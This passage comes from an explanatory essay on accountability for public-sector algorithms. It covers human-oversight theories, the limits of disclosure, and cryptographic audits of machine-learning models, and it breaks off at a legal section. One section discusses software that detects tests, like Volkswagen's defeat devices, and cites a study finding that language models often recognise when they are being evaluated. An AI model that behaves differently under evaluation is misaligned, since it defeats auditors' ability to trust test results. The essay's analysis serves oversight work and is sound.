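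Enforcement raises the same question. Hobbes, whose picture of the state runs through Rahwan's article, thought that covenants without the sword are only words. An auditor who discovers that a car shifts risk onto pedestrians achieves little unless someone can order the manufacturer to change the software. The Etzionis describe an "enforcer" program that would warn a military contractor about its weak cyber defences and, if the contractor did nothing, alert its clients or suspend its security clearance. The program could suspend the clearance only because a government had issued it and could revoke it. The Etzionis also want humans to have the final say over the guardians, and an off switch on every system, but the person with access to the switch will usually work for the organisation that profits from leaving the system on.

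## Theories of what makes human oversight and accountability real

Suppose the benefits agency from the voting example has chosen a setting and switched on its fraud software. The software scores each claim from 0 to 100 and sends every claim above 80 to a caseworker, who either suspends the payment or clears the claim. The caseworker has four minutes per file, sees the score but not the reasons for it, and must write a report to a supervisor after clearing a claim. The agency can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop, but it is harder to say whether the caseworker controls anything. The main theories disagree about this because they test for different things.

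### The work that automation leaves behind

The oldest of these theories comes from process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

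Taking over gets harder the less often operators do it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again by the time they have to take over, when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. On manually run plants they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, which is impossible for someone who has to take over in seconds.

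Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so asking the operator to judge those decisions is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

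The caseworker has one advantage over a plant operator, which is that a benefit claim can wait while someone thinks about it. But caseworkers lose skill just as operators do. When the agency first installs the software, its caseworkers have investigated claims by hand for years and can tell when a score looks odd. Ten years later, most of them may never have investigated a claim without a score. Bainbridge reported the same concern about the automated plants of 1983, which relied on the skills of former manual operators. On this view, the caseworker's oversight gets worse every year even if the agency changes nothing.

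Bainbridge suggested giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The agency could similarly send caseworkers some files without a score. For failures that happen within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that nobody should build the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Training is most necessary where the automation rarely fails, which is also where managers will find it hardest to justify. Training can also backfire, for instance when a company drills operators to follow instructions and then relies on them to use their own judgment in an emergency. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) argues more generally that training, procedures and design can worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

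### Answering to someone

A skilled and attentive caseworker might still answer to nobody. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship with five elements: an actor, a forum that the actor answers to, explanation, judgment and possible consequences. In another article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people usually mean when they praise an official for being accountable. A caseworker who writes careful notes on every file has the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if somebody with power over the caseworker reads those notes.

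In the example, the supervisor is a forum of sorts, but the caseworker has to explain every cleared claim and no suspended ones. The caseworker therefore answers for letting fraud through, but not for cutting off an honest family's income. A caseworker who wanted to avoid trouble would suspend nearly every claim, and all five of Bovens's elements would still be present.

Maranke Wieringa and Madalina Busuioc have each applied Bovens's scheme to algorithms. One difficulty is deciding who the actor is. The caseworker suspended the payment, but an analyst chose 80 as the threshold, a vendor built the software and the head of the agency bought it. A tribunal that hears the claimant's appeal can restore the payment, but will probably never ask the analyst about the threshold. Explanation is also a problem. If the caseworker can only say that the score was 83, the tribunal has nothing to judge.

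### Control without anyone on the spot

Bovens's account covers who must answer for a decision, which is different from who controlled it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define control itself in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. "Meaningful human control" was already a popular demand in the debate about autonomous weapons, but nobody had said exactly what it meant. Having a person present is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on controls very little.

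Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. Under this theory, the process that leads to a person's action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs rescuing, agree that this is a good reason to go outside, and stay indoors anyway. Their behaviour does not respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same two requirements to people and machines acting together, calling the first tracking and the second tracing.

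Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the fraud software it would go roughly like this:

- if a claimant were hiding income, the system would flag the claim;
- if the claimant were not hiding income, the system would not flag it.

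Both have to hold across a wide range of circumstances, though not with perfect reliability. Good results on past cases do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The fraud software might similarly have learned to associate frequent changes of address with cheating. It would flag an honest claimant who had moved five times to get away from a violent partner, and a caseworker who saw only the score would have no way to catch the mistake.

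Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system. They need not be the last to act. We trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink, and we may likewise trace responsibility for a machine's action back to a designer or a manager.

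In the agency, the analyst may know that the score is unreliable for people who move often, but assume that caseworkers will correct for this. The caseworker expects to take the blame but thinks the score is reliable. Neither meets both halves of the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though both are doing their jobs competently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

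A system can also be under meaningful human control when nobody is watching it. If software stops a child benefit on the child's eighteenth birthday, and an official understands the rule and takes responsibility for it, adding a caseworker would not increase control. A system under human control can still be bad. A minister who deliberately sets the software to cut off as many people as possible is in control of it. The theory does not settle whose reasons count, which is the disagreement that Rahwan wanted society to negotiate.

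### Four conditions for the person in the role

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, ask more of the individual overseer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

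- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. The caseworker can clear a claim, so this seems to be satisfied. But if the supervisor routinely reversed cleared claims, the caseworker would have only a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that is not connected to anything.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the risk and about how to avert it. The caseworker, with four minutes and a number, does not.
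- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. A caseworker with a savings target to meet may not.

Sterz and colleagues sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, because causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. A caseworker who could not have known that a score was wrong is therefore not morally responsible for acting on it, regardless of the agency's rules. All of these conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given job.

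They also list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, including training, time pressure and the design of the job. Accountability can help, because people who expect to explain themselves may pay more attention. But if they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may let through outputs they know are wrong. The agency's reporting rule, which gave it a forum in Bovens's sense, could therefore make the caseworker less effective. One remedy is to show the score only after the caseworker has formed a view of the claim.

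Others have arrived at similar lists. According to Universiteit Leiden's summary (2026), Melanie Fink's chapter on the EU AI Act's oversight article considers the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles from work psychology, partly in the hope that overseers who find the job meaningful will be more motivated to do it well.

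With small changes to the example, the theories come apart:

| Arrangement | Accountable? | Under meaningful human control? | Effective oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caseworker sees only the score, but a tribunal can question and discipline the caseworker over any decision | Yes | Depends on the people behind the software | No |
| The caseworker has the time, knowledge and authority to correct the score, and wants to, but nobody reviews the work | No | Probably | Yes |
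| Software ends child benefit at 18 with no caseworker, and an official who understands the rule stands behind it | Only if some body can question and sanction the official | Yes | No, because nobody supervises it |
| A well-informed caseworker suspends valid claims to meet a savings target | Only if some body can question and sanction the caseworker | Possibly | No |

An agency that wants all three properties must arrange each separately. The first arrangement is probably the most tempting to an organisation worried about lawsuits, but it is the worst for the caseworker.

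### More than one overseer

Even the best individual reviewer cannot detect some mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly flags 6% of honest claimants born abroad and 3% of other honest claimants. Discovering this difference requires knowing how many honest claims in each group the software did not flag, and the reviewer never sees those files.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework produced at a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. It adds to the basic definition of human oversight that the people assigned must be trained for the role and must aim to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. Error detection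 is more demanding, and synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone, is the most demanding.

The framework has two layers. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer, and their tools, goals and working conditions. One person can have a role in both. For example, the caseworker may use the score to decide a claim and also report that the scores look wrong.

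Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three sublayers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm, which is the caseworker's job. In systemic oversight, someone looks at results in aggregate and can retrain the software or reorganise the work. An analyst in this role could find the gap between 6% and 3%. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by ordering the agency to retrain the model. The people in these sublayers need to communicate, because a caseworker who notices a pattern usually cannot change the software.

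For monitoring to work, overseers must have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and intervention must be feasible at the time. The caseworker lacks the right information, so better training in interpreting scores would not help much.

Members of the group turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. It is useful to learn this before a system goes live, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that use the template cause less harm.

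In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that even a well-designed set of roles can fail to account for how people acquire the judgment they need. Banks treats expertise as something that professionals build and maintain through dealings with others, so oversight depends on the relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and the people affected by their decisions. A caseworker who asks a colleague about a strange file may learn that the whole office has had a run of them, but may not ask if the fraud score looks certain enough. Banks also cites a finding that leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and worries that people who get used to this will tolerate less criticism from colleagues. That finding concerns chatbots, so it is weak evidence about fraud scores, but many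 caseworkers will soon use both. Banks's essay is more an argument than a test, though an agency could easily try its main suggestion by giving caseworkers an hour a week to discuss difficult files with one another and with the developers.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that governments should stop relying on the caseworker as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents. Of these, 23 were proposed or passed laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned disputed risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. They take three approaches:

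- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, often with a right to ask for human review afterwards.
- 14 stress human discretion, usually by pointing out that officials are free to override the algorithm.
- 7 demand "meaningful" human input. None of them defines it precisely, but they suggest that people should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it.

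The first of two flaws Green finds in these policies is that the evidence does not support them. If a ban on solely automated decisions is read literally, an agency can avoid it by having someone click "suspend" on each file. A right to later review helps only claimants who know about it, and only after their payments have stopped. Green concludes from the research that people given discretion are bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm often does not help and can increase their trust in wrong answers. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

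Human discretion can make decisions less accurate. Suppose that 85 of 100 flagged claims are fraudulent. If the agency suspends all 100, it makes 85 correct decisions. If a caseworker instead clears 20 of them, of which 8 are honest and 12 fraudulent, the number of correct decisions falls to 81. In general, overriding a yes-or-no recommendation improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

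However, the caseworker has also cut the number of honest people who lose their benefits from 15 to 7. If wrongly suspending a claim is more than one and a half times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the caseworker has improved the decisions overall. Green accepts that the meaning of "improve" depends on the context. Many of the overrides Green criticises were also harmful by almost any standard, such as judges detaining people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Still, a finding that people make an algorithm less accurate does not by itself show that they make its decisions worse.

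The other flaw is that oversight policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a decision, and if it does, it raises all the concerns that discretion was supposed to settle. Agencies can also change how they describe an algorithm when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

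Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify every algorithm. If a system's purpose is unjust, catching its errors makes it more efficient at doing the wrong thing and harder to oppose.

### Who absorbs the blame

Policies that rely on oversight also move blame down to the person operating the system. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and run it.

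One of Elish's cases is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". It later came out that a pipe involved in the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

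Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power, since they turned off the pumps, but lacked epistemic access, because the instruments misled them. Asking whether someone had both is a better guide to blame than asking who touched the controls last. Elish's cases are well-known disasters, so they show how blame can shift but not how often it does. Green sees the same shift of blame in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and disciplined the officers involved, although the chief also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

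### Institutional oversight and what it cannot catch

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses are off limits however accurate the software is, and Green cites arguments that police facial recognition is one of them. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

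If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them. The agency then has to show that its staff can oversee the algorithm, preferably through experiments with laypeople first and practitioners later. It also has to plan how it will monitor the staff once the system is running.

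In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to public comments.

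The benefits agency would fail at the first stage. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive takes a lot of discretion, unlike checking whether their income is above a limit, and the agency has no evidence that caseworkers decide better with the score than without it. Green's proposal also repairs the relationship that Bovens describes, because the head of the agency becomes the actor and the council becomes the forum.

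Sterz and colleagues think the evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green suggests. Operators have caught machine errors in some studies, and better design can help. In one approach, the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts alone; otherwise, a person chooses from it. This makes the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. Green might not object to using such arrangements where tests show that they work. The two sides disagree mostly about what to assume before testing, and for decisions that can take away someone's income, Green's assumption that oversight will fail seems safer.

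The dispute is also partly about words. Baum and Laux (2026) call the vocabulary of human involvement "vexingly ambiguous" in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Green, for example, uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. Gaube and colleagues would call that real-time oversight, and much of what Green wants instead resembles their systemic and compliance layers.

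A more serious objection is that both of Green's stages come before adoption, and systems change afterwards. Suppose the council approves the fraud software in January because it tested well. In July the government starts requiring claimants to report their income weekly instead of monthly. Many honest people report late, and the software, which was trained to treat late reports as a sign of fraud, flags them. Nothing in the January report was false. The caseworkers see more flagged claims and may conclude that fraud is rising. Someone in a systemic role who tracked how many suspensions the tribunal reversed would notice the problem within a few months.

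Green partly anticipates this and would require agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm, because judges' use of risk scores has shifted over time, and to check overrides for racial disparities. But monitoring achieves little unless someone must act on the results. A council could force a response by making its approval of the algorithm expire after a year, or lapse if the reversal rate passes a set limit. Even then, a council counting on the savings from fraud detection may not look very hard at the report.

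Prior approval is even harder for AI agents. A council that approves a fraud score at least knows what kind of decision it is approving, which it would not know with an agent. Real-time oversight may not solve this problem, because Gaube and colleagues concede that it may be infeasible where several AI systems interact. They suggest that such systems may also need containment, meaning limits that developers build in before deployment. The council would then approve those limits, and would need evidence that the systems stay within them.

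## What disclosing an algorithm can prove and what it cannot

A council deciding whether to approve a benefits agency's fraud software needs to know what the software does. It could order the agency to publish everything, including the program, its training data and a record of past decisions. Experts could then answer some questions within a day, such as whether the software uses claimants' nationality. But they still might not be able to say how it would score a claimant whose circumstances nobody had thought to test.

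In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the best-known case for disclosure, law professor Frank Pasquale argued that banks, search engines and credit bureaus know more and more about people, who know hardly anything about how these firms judge them. People cannot correct mistakes in a score they cannot see, and regulators cannot find discrimination in it. Danielle Citron and Pasquale had already called openness "essential" for scoring systems in *The Scored Society* (2014). Pasquale favoured "qualified transparency", in which trusted bodies see things the general public does not, and did not want every formula published online.

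How much disclosure helps depends on why the algorithm is opaque. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the nature of machine learning itself. Publishing an algorithm ends the secrecy, but it makes up for a lack of expertise only if experts examine the code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw that went unnoticed for two years in security software whose code anyone could read. Publication does not reduce the opacity that comes from machine learning. Burrell's example is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into steps that people would recognise.

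### What each kind of access shows

Suppose the agency's program multiplies a claimant's number of late income reports by one weight and their number of address changes by another, then adds the results. The code contains this formula but not the weights, which the software learned from past cases. A claimant with one late report and five address changes scores 87 if the weights are 12 and 15, which is above the threshold of 80, but 22 if the weights are 12 and 2. Someone who has read only the code cannot tell which weights the agency uses.

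In a model with two weights, seeing the weights settles the matter. A large language model has billions, so an outsider learns more by running it than by reading it. Other kinds of access answer other questions:

| What an outsider can see | What they can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Which facts the program uses, how it learns and where the threshold is | The rule it learned |
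| Weights, with code to run them | The score for any invented claim, or for two claims that differ in one detail | Whether the agency really uses these weights |
| Training data | Whether some groups are over-represented, or past suspicion stands in for proven fraud | What the model learned from the data |
| Inputs and outputs of past decisions | How often the software flags each group | Why the rates differ |
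| Logs | Which version scored a claim, and what the caseworker then did | Whether anyone has altered the log |

Training data can reveal a problem before anyone runs the model. Kroll and colleagues cite police stops in New York from 2004 to 2012, when Black and Hispanic people made up 52% of residents but 83% of stops. A model trained on these records might send officers after the same groups again, but someone would still have to run it to find out.

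No one can test every case. If the fraud software used 30 yes-or-no facts about each claimant, there would be over a billion possible claims, and a million tests would cover less than 0.1% of them. Access to the code makes testing much more efficient. If the code shows that the program treats everyone with more than three moves alike, one test can cover them all. It is also mathematically impossible for any procedure to decide correctly, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. Engineers can still prove such properties of particular programs, especially programs they wrote with a proof in mind, and Airbus does this for some of its flight software.

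### Gaming and other costs of openness

Disclosure can also make an algorithm less effective. The US tax agency looks for details in tax returns that have been associated with evasion in the past. If it published a list of these details, evaders would avoid them and the list would stop being useful. Kroll and colleagues note that this danger is greatest for signs that are easy to change and only loosely connected to what the agency wants to know. A benefit cheat can easily stop reporting changes of address, but will find it harder to hide a salary. Some gaming is welcome, since claimants who learn that late reports count against them may start reporting on time.

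Random checks make gaming the rule less effective. If the agency investigated a random 2% of unflagged claims each month, a cheat who knew the rule perfectly would still have about a 21% chance of being investigated within a year. The gaming objection also applies only to disclosing details of the rule. A public register entry that gives the software's purpose, or a table of its error rates, does not help anyone evade the rule.

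In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency, and three of them seem especially strong. First, exposure often works by shaming people, so it has little effect on organisations that can live with the shame. They mention data brokers, whose industry has so far withstood calls for openness. If a bad practice continues after exposure, the public may become more cynical. Second, understanding a system often requires experimenting with it as well as seeing it. Third, systems change, so even the complete code and data give only a snapshot.

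Ananny and Crawford conclude that scrutiny should cover the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself. This is good advice for the benefits agency, because the published model would not show that caseworkers have four minutes for each file and must write a report after clearing a claim. *Transparent to whom* adds that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Both objections apply more strongly to publishing material in the hope that someone will use it than to disclosing it to a tribunal that has to decide a case.

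### Proving that a rule was followed

Kroll and colleagues look for a way to check a decision without publishing everything behind it. They start with a modest goal, procedural regularity, which means that an organisation announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in every case. It should be possible to verify that:

- the organisation used the same rule for every decision;
- it fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect;
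- anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controlled any random numbers involved.

The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The organisation combines a file with a long random number, called the opening key, and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, and the organisation cannot find a different file and key that produce the same fingerprint. The key is important when the file is short. If the file held only a three-digit number and no key were used, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 1,000 possible numbers and find the match.

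A cryptographic commitment does not stop an organisation from committing to meaningless data or later refusing to reveal it. A court could then assume the worst, but it would be better to know in advance that the committed data is valid. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this by showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

Suppose Ann wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Bob puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. Ann can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she has to guess, and would answer correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers Bob is convinced, but he hasn't learned what colour either ball is. Proofs about software work similarly, with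 random mathematical questions about the committed data instead of swaps.

An organisation can therefore commit separately to its rule, the facts of a case and its decision, then prove that applying the rule to those facts gives that decision. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing any of the three.

### A visa lottery that applicants can check

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which awarded 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. Officials grouped applicants into six regions, put each region's applicants in random order and took a set number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspected favouritism, and winners could face reprisals from people who took a visa as evidence that the winner had secretly collaborated with the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors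 and lax management produced incorrect results.

Publishing the program would not have removed the suspicion, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody could reproduce a draw. An official could run such a program many times and keep the result they liked best. If each applicant has a 1% chance in each run, a friend of the official is more than 99% likely to win at least once in 500 runs.

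Suppose that one region has 1,000 applicants for ten visas. A simplified version of the redesigned lottery would work like this:

1. Before applications open, the State Department publishes a commitment to its program and to a secret seed, a starting number for the program's random choices. Say the seed is 417.
2. When applications close, the department publishes a commitment to the full list, in a form that lets applicants check that they are on it.
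3. At a public ceremony, someone draws three numbered balls, which give 905. The department adds this to the seed and keeps the last three digits of the total, so 1,322 becomes 322.
4. The program computes a ticket number for each applicant from 322 and their application number. The ten lowest tickets win.
5. The department reveals the program, the seed and the opening key. An applicant checks them against the commitment, adds 905, computes their own ticket and compares it with the highest winning ticket.
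6. The department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it treated the whole list this way and that the winners had the ten lowest tickets. The proof does not reveal who else applied.

Whatever seed the department chose, each of the 1,000 possible draws gives a different final number, so with fair balls all these numbers are equally likely. People at the ceremony cannot aim for a particular result either, because they do not know the seed. A real lottery would use a much longer seed, since three digits allow only 1,000 outcomes. The department must also fix the list before the ceremony, because otherwise it could give a friend a winning application number.

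These checks prove that the department applied the announced program to everyone on the list and that nobody picked the winners, but not that everyone on the list is real. Kroll and colleagues point out that the department could add invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked. Preventing this is technically difficult. The department could also compute the result in private, dislike it and claim to have lost the seed. Everybody would notice, but officials might still get a second draw.

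The checks also don't show that the rule is fair. If the program gave one region half as many visas as another with the same number of applicants, every check would still succeed. The benefits agency could prove to each claimant that their score came from the same model as everyone else's, which would stop an official from secretly singling out a neighbour. But the claimant who moved five times to escape a violent partner would still have a misleading score, even though the proof was valid.

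Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that the rule itself has some properties. For example, a lender could run its software twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and prove that the credit score stays the same. But someone has to choose which property to prove. A hiring program that ignores gender may still rely on how long people stayed in past jobs, which can disadvantage women who left work to have children.

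### Software that recognises a test

The council could also judge the software by its behaviour, as Rahwan recommends. Rahwan compares the main risk to the "defeat devices" in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which passed laboratory emissions tests but polluted far more on the road, where the software turned down the emissions controls. A self-driving car's software might similarly detect a simulator because the simulator contains too many ethical dilemmas.

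Language models can recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to beat the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of that.

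Commitments do not solve this problem. They can show that the agency uses the same model the auditor tested, but that model could still behave differently during a test, as a car's software does when it contains a defeat device. Rahwan asks for monitoring in real conditions, which is fairly easy with a fraud score because an auditor can pick real claims at random after the software has scored them, when it is too late for the software to react.

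Auditors also need test data that is independent of the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy on data its developer knew beforehand, yet score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

### Verifiable audits of machine learning

An audit can follow the lottery's order of steps, with the developer committing before the auditor chooses the test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. The auditor decides what to measure and what result is acceptable, the developer commits to the model's weights, and the auditor only then chooses the test texts. The developer returns a score with a proof that the committed model achieved it. With texts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with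 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations, not the complete protocol. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

This proof does not cover how the developer trained the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an older system, ZkAudit, that covers training. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about both.

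Auditing simple statistics already takes little computing time. *ZK-SR117* (2026) tests a method for proving how much a lending model's approval rates differ between groups, using 32,768 real mortgage applications in 32 batches. Each batch took less than four seconds to prove, and the overall result was within 0.0029 of the true value. The benefits agency could prove the difference in its flagging rates in much the same way, but to prove how often the software flags honest claimants in each group, it would first have to find out who is honest, which cryptography cannot do. Proving that a model treats similar individuals alike is much harder. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that for one such method, FairProof, the proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

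A provider that passes an audit could still switch to a cheaper model the next day. To rule this out, it would have to prove that individual answers came from the audited model, which takes a lot of computation for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the proof must account for every intermediate value in the computation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

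However, the time needed to produce proofs is falling quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces a proof for a whole reply from a model with 32 billion parameters and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for much larger models. The table compares them with zkLLM, an earlier system. The times are only a rough guide because they come from different hardware and tasks.

| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights? | Described by |
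|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens, including the whole reply | 92.5 seconds | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | By default, the one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | Yes | Solberg |

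Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but it applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time, so the proof is useful to a provider's users only if the provider serves them the whole-number version. Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors.

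Checking only part of the computation also saves work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a run of a 70-billion-parameter model in which the prover committed to all 163 parts of the computation but proved only five, three of them chosen at random. Three random picks would catch a single altered part only about 2% of the time, but if the provider altered one part in each of 100 answers, the checks would catch at least one alteration about 84% of the time. This is probably enough to deter a company that cheats routinely to save money, but not one that wants to falsify a single important decision. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the work to milliseconds by opening only selected paths through the model. Its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and must include the weights along those paths.

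*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the audit on trusted hardware. A protected part of the processor runs the audit and signs the result, keeping the weights from the auditor and the test data from the developer. This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Even the cheaper proofs become expensive for AI agents that process many tokens. At Sable's rate, proving the work of an agent that processes 10 million tokens would take about 63 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $156. The proof would show that the committed model chose each command, but it would not verify what the agent's tools returned. It would show whether the agent had permission to run those commands only if someone had written down the limits precisely enough to include them in the proof.

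## What laws and courts require

A cryptographic proof can show that a credit bureau calculated a score as announced, but only the law can oblige the bureau to prove or explain anything. Suppose a lender buys scores from a bureau and rejects everyone below 60. Maria applies for a €5,000 loan and scores 52. An employee opens her file, sees the score and confirms the refusal ten seconds later. In Europe, Maria's rights depend heavily on whether that brief review counts as a human decision.

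### The ban on solely automated decisions

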